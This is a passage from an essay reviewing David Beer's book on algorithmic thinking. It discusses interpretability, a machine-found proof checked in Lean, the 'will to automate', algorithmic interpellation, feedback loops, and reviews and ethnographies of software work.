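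Beer's prediction is therefore about half right. A complete explanation of the largest models looks more distant than many researchers had hoped, but engineers can read more of a model's internal activity than they could when he wrote. His account of the cause is less convincing. The companies that build these systems are paying people to explain them, which an industry that prized mystery would be unlikely to do. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research. But Beer was writing about members of the public who want to know why a system treated them as it did, and a tool in Anthropic's laboratory does not help a borrower who has been refused a loan.

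### A proof that people can check

Beer opens the book's fifth chapter, *The Presences of Nonknowledge*, with a 1994 forecast by Leon Cooper, a Nobel laureate who worked on neural systems. Cooper predicted that the twenty-first century would bring machines able to reason, and expected people to grow comfortable with them. He thought that problems "beyond the capacity of our minds" would probably be solved "in interaction with" these machines.

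Mathematics now offers a good test of what people know when that happens. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Waves may focus extremely strongly, but if the conjecture is true, they do so only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese technology site DoNews that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension from its models on 18 October 2026 and had a version in Lean the next day. Lean is a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

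So people know that the conjecture is true without having to trust the model. Lean checks a step the same way whether it came from a professor, a neural network or a lucky guess. A person still has to read the formal statement to see what the proof establishes, but the statement can be far shorter than the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a result on the zeta function, from an earlier OpenAI release, with a nine-line formal statement and a 199-page paper.

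OpenAI acknowledged that knowing the conjecture is true is different from understanding why. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), it called its new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results. The models wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and Yang reports that its key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Mathematicians can study that equation, teach it and try it on other problems without learning anything about the network that produced it. Cooper's interaction still takes place, but much of it happens after the machine has finished.

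It is much less clear how the model found the equation. Some of this ignorance is of the kind that Beer and Fazi describe, but some of it remains because OpenAI chose not to publish information it could release at any time, such as its prompts. For the earlier release, on 6 October, Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had supplied its prompts for only ten of the proofs, each with a compressed summary of the model's attempts at the problem.

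Human mathematicians often can't say where an idea came from either, and nobody rejects a theorem for that reason. The missing explanation matters more for predicting future results. OpenAI's earlier release contained full or partial results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given the model. People can use that record to estimate the model's chances on the next problem, but without knowing how it finds its proofs, they can't say much about why it solves some problems and not others.

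The local smoothing proof would have to sit near both ends of the second axis of Beer's plane, because the result is about as certain as knowledge gets but the search behind it is obscure. The axis needs to separate what a system finds from how it finds it. This also helps show where opacity does most harm. Lean can check a proof without an account of how it was found, but no comparable program can confirm that a bank was right to refuse a mortgage. The bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, so the applicant has to rely on the reasons for the refusal.

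## The will to automate and the reception of the book

The will to automate, the drive to extend automation, is Beer's most general explanation for why a bank would hand its mortgage decisions to a program. In his newsletter post, he lists it among the ideas that frame the book, separately from the four concepts he uses to analyse tensions. Ural reports that Beer derives it from the French philosopher Michel Foucault's "will to know".

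Foucault used the phrase for a drive to produce knowledge that runs through a society's institutions, regardless of what any one person in them is curious about. His best-known case is sex in nineteenth-century Europe. He argued that Victorian doctors, teachers and courts constantly questioned people about sex and recorded the answers, despite the period's reputation for silence on the subject. Nobody planned this, but people came to think of sex as holding a truth about them that experts ought to extract. An expert who classified somebody as abnormal also gained a say in what happened to that person.

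Automation might work in a similar way. Engineers, managers and investors have their own reasons for automating a task, but they may all assume that a job done by a person just hasn't been automated yet. Anyone who wants to keep a person in the job then has to justify it. This reading goes a little further than Ural's summary, though it fits Beer's view that makers design these systems around continual advance.

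### Why automation spreads

The will to automate doesn't explain why automation keeps spreading if that spread is the only evidence for it. The explanation would be circular, like that of the medical student in a Molière play who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The idea needs independent evidence, such as organisations that automate when it doesn't pay, or that go on trusting a system after it has failed.

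Airoldi (2023) provides some support in *Computational authority in platform society*, arguing that automated decision-making keeps a strong authority despite its documented failures and biases because people see mathematics as objective and neutral. Airoldi cites Beer's 2017 article on the role of technological myths in this. A shared faith in automation would explain why that authority persists, but so would failures that cost the system's owner very little. For example, when a bank wrongly refuses a good borrower, the borrower loses the house and the bank loses only some interest.

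*The Paradox of Agency* gives the rival account that the demand for ever-increasing profit governs the move from human labour to autonomous systems. Competition can drive this move. Suppose insurers can pay £30 to have a person settle a claim or £3 to have a program do it. If one insurer switches to the program and cuts its premiums, its rivals have to follow or lose customers, even if all their directors dislike automation. This account doesn't need a will to automate, and it makes testable predictions, such as that firms will automate less where wages are low.

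Beer's concept is more useful when nobody knows what the savings will be. A director who buys the program is betting on the £3 figure, which probably came from the company selling it. If the program needs so much checking that each claim ends up costing £35, the expectation of profit led to the purchase, rather than profit itself, and Beer studies expectations. Competition may explain why firms copy the automation that works, and a shared faith may help explain why they try so much that doesn't. The insurer's next decision would show which is stronger. If it drops the program within a year, financial results are driving its choices, but if it keeps the program and blames the staff, that supports Beer's argument.

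In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on capability. The insurer's program might be ready in March, but the firm might then spend three years rewriting contracts and retraining its claims handlers.

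Slow automation is compatible with Beer's will to automate, since people may want something badly and still get it slowly. But if the same drive is at work in a trading firm and a hospital, it can't explain why one automates years before the other. Overstepping explains part of the difference, because some managers hold back for fear of objections, but it doesn't explain delays at a firm whose customers wouldn't mind. The will to automate seems best understood as a name for a widely shared expectation, and as one of several causes of automation. If treated as the main cause, it explains less than profit does.

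### Hailed by a system

Beer's concluding chapter also discusses "algorithmic interpellation", a term he credits to Rosie DuBrin and Ashley Gorham (2021). Interpellation is the process by which people encounter a culture's values and adopt them as their own. Printculture notes that most accounts trace the word's currency to a 1970 essay by the French Marxist Louis Althusser. In Althusser's famous illustration, a police officer calls out "Hey, you there!" in the street, and a person who turns round accepts both that they are the one addressed and that the law may address them. Beer applies this image to algorithmic systems, writing that they hail people and that resisting the temptation to turn and face them "is not really an option".

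A list headed "recommended for you" hails people in roughly Althusser's sense, because a viewer who clicks has partly accepted the description. But viewers ignore recommendations every day. Beer's claim that nobody can decline is much more plausible for systems such as a landlord's automated credit check. A tenant who refuses the check doesn't get the flat, and one who agrees to it accepts the landlord's terms but not necessarily the system's picture of her. She may not even know that a program has scored her, in which case she hasn't responded to a hail at all. Calling both cases "interpellation" blurs persuasion with compulsion. A right to appeal would help the tenant a good deal but do almost nothing for the viewer, who is already free to ignore the list.

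### Loops upon loops

Beer doubts that algorithmic thinking can be completely understood. In the book he attributes this to constant change and variety, and in an article from the same year he adds that causes are hard to identify. The article, *The problem of researching a recursive society* (Beer, 2022), describes a society in which the data from one action shape the next action, which then produces more data. Beer takes one such loop from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which a company's analytics shape a service, people use it, and the company feeds data on their behaviour back into the analytics. He uses the term "data coiling" for the way many such loops accumulate and run into one another.

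Imagine two equally good cafés on the same street. In the first week, by chance, café A gets six visits through a map app and café B gets four. The app lists the busier café first, and 70 of the next 100 customers pick the one listed first. Café A now has 76 visits and café B has 34. A researcher who looked at these totals would conclude that customers prefer A by more than two to one and that the app ranked the cafés correctly, even though the cafés are equally good.

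Beer draws on the philosopher Yuk Hui, who holds that the cause of what happens in a loop is the whole loop, not its starting point. Beer concludes that researchers have "no space outside from which to pull at the threads". This conclusion is too pessimistic in the case of the cafés. The app's makers could test the effect of position without finding out where the loop began, by listing A first for 100 randomly chosen users and B first for another 100. If the café on top gets 70 visits both times, position rather than quality explains the whole gap.

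His argument about history is stronger. By the time anyone runs the test, café A may have spent its extra takings on a better cook, and a guidebook may have copied the ranking. The experiment can measure the current effect of ranking position, but not what the street would have been like without the app. Outsiders also can't run the experiment unless the company lets them.

In *Reflexivity, contingency and platforms*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan enjoyed the article but worries that its overlapping coils merge into a system of power that no one could ever analyse. He argues that people can learn how a particular loop works and change what they do, and that groups can campaign to spread this knowledge. Some people are also more entangled than others, and a sociologist can ask who and why. The same objection applies to Beer's claim that nobody can avoid turning round when a system hails them,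 because it leaves no room for differences between people.

Carrigan also doubts that data coils differ in kind from the way past actions have always shaped present ones. Customers chose the busier café before there were apps. Beer concedes much of this. He writes that the social world has always fed back on itself, but that the loops have multiplied, sped up and become part of the infrastructure people live with. They disagree mainly about whether a large enough increase in feedback justifies a new name for society.

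### The reviews

Ural reviews the book warmly. He considers the subject undertheorised and values the book for supplying concepts that he expects to guide future research. He lists five, adding "algorithmic empathy" to the four in the chapter titles without explaining it. He also praises Beer for treating algorithmic systems as constantly changing, and for neither celebrating them nor predicting disaster. His one reservation is that the intended readership is hard to define, but he soon treats this as a strength, naming fields that could benefit from the book, from the sociology of the arts to the sociology of emotions.

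The reservation deserves more weight than Ural gives it. A book for computer scientists would have to show how the concepts apply to real systems, and a book for theorists would have to show what they add to Foucault or Bataille. Ural calls the concepts potent but doesn't test them on a case of his own, so his praise suggests that they are interesting more than that they work.

In an endorsement on a bookseller's page for *The Tensions of Algorithmic Thinking*, Taina Bucher of the University of Oslo calls the book a "treasure trove" for readers interested in the social theory of machine learning. Her praise counts for less than a review, because publishers choose endorsements to sell books and Beer draws on her work in his article on recursion. Florian Jaton, who studies how people make algorithms, reviewed the book in French in June 2025. The review is listed under Beer's name in the *Revue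 d'anthropologie des connaissances* index of authors whose work the journal has discussed (*Auteurs d'une œuvre commentée*).

### Adverts, recollections and programmers at work

Jaton's own research is a useful contrast with Beer's, although the arguments that follow concern the study of algorithms and software in general, not Beer's book. Unlike Ural, who sees too little theory, Jaton thinks there is too little description, and estimates in *Software actually* that there are very few detailed accounts of how people build software, perhaps ten at most.

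Florian Jaton spent two years as a participant observer in a computer science laboratory that designs image-processing algorithms for *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021). He told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that he couldn't follow the programming even after a crash course in the mathematics, and that the programmers were often too absorbed for him to interrupt with questions. He and the laboratory's members agreed that he would build a small image-processing project himself and call for help when he got stuck. He recorded the screens and the conversation over eight help sessions, which gave him evidence of programming as it happened.

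Jaton found that designing an algorithm includes making what computer scientists call a ground truth, a reference database that defines the right answers. For example, a team that wants software to find the main object in a photograph needs photographs in which people have already marked it. If those people nearly always chose faces, the algorithm that scores best may be little more than a face detector. Critics can therefore ask who marked the photographs and press for different ones.

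He fears that much criticism has the opposite effect. Scholars who study algorithms from "the offices of critical sociologists", through finished reports and papers, make them look abstract and inscrutable, and so hard to fight. *L'assemblée des algorithmes* (Alexandre, 2021), a review of Jaton's book, describes twenty years of public debate that presented algorithms as a power in themselves. Beer's adverts and his interviews with neural network pioneers are open to this criticism because they don't lead a reader to a database or a decision that somebody could change.

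Interviews can also mislead. Jaton discusses the sociologist Paula Bialski, who began the research for her book *Middle Tech* (2024) by talking to Silicon Valley developers, who described late nights spent perfecting revolutionary software. She then spent six months inside a Berlin company that makes navigation software, and made return visits over almost two years. The developers there mostly maintained and repaired old code, and used skill to judge when it was good enough. Jaton's explanation is that people often give an unfamiliar interviewer the answers they think the interviewer expects.

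Bialski's findings complicate Beer's idea of a will to automate, since a drive that dominates the interviews may be weak in the office. They do support his claim that systems never settle, because developers now release updates so often that software hardly has a final version. But the developers she studied seem to have changed their software largely to keep it running, whereas Beer attributes the constant change to an ideal of advancement.

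Still, adverts are the right evidence for part of Beer's question, because they are a primary source on how people present and imagine automation. A researcher who spent two years beside programmers would learn very little about why a bank thinks its customers want a human being. Bialski found that talk of excellence did circulate in the company, even though it had little effect on the daily work. And if Airoldi is right that people keep their faith in calculation even when it fails, researchers should study where that faith is promoted, including in marketing. But an advert can't show whether its readers believed it. To learn what people accept, a researcher has to ask them, as in the experiment with job seekers.

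Beer's approach also lets him cover several industries in a short book, whereas Jaton spent two years in one laboratory. Burzlaff (2026), reviewing a different volume of theory in *The algorithmic condition and its limits*, complains that theorists of algorithms abstract and generalise much as the algorithms do, and overlook the single case that fits no pattern. This criticism applies less to Beer than to many theorists, because he starts from particulars such as a single advert or hand-built machine. But he chose them because they illustrate a tension, and an advert that showed none would have had no obvious place in the book. Sampling all the mortgage adverts in the *Financial Times* that year would at least show whether Investec's was typical.
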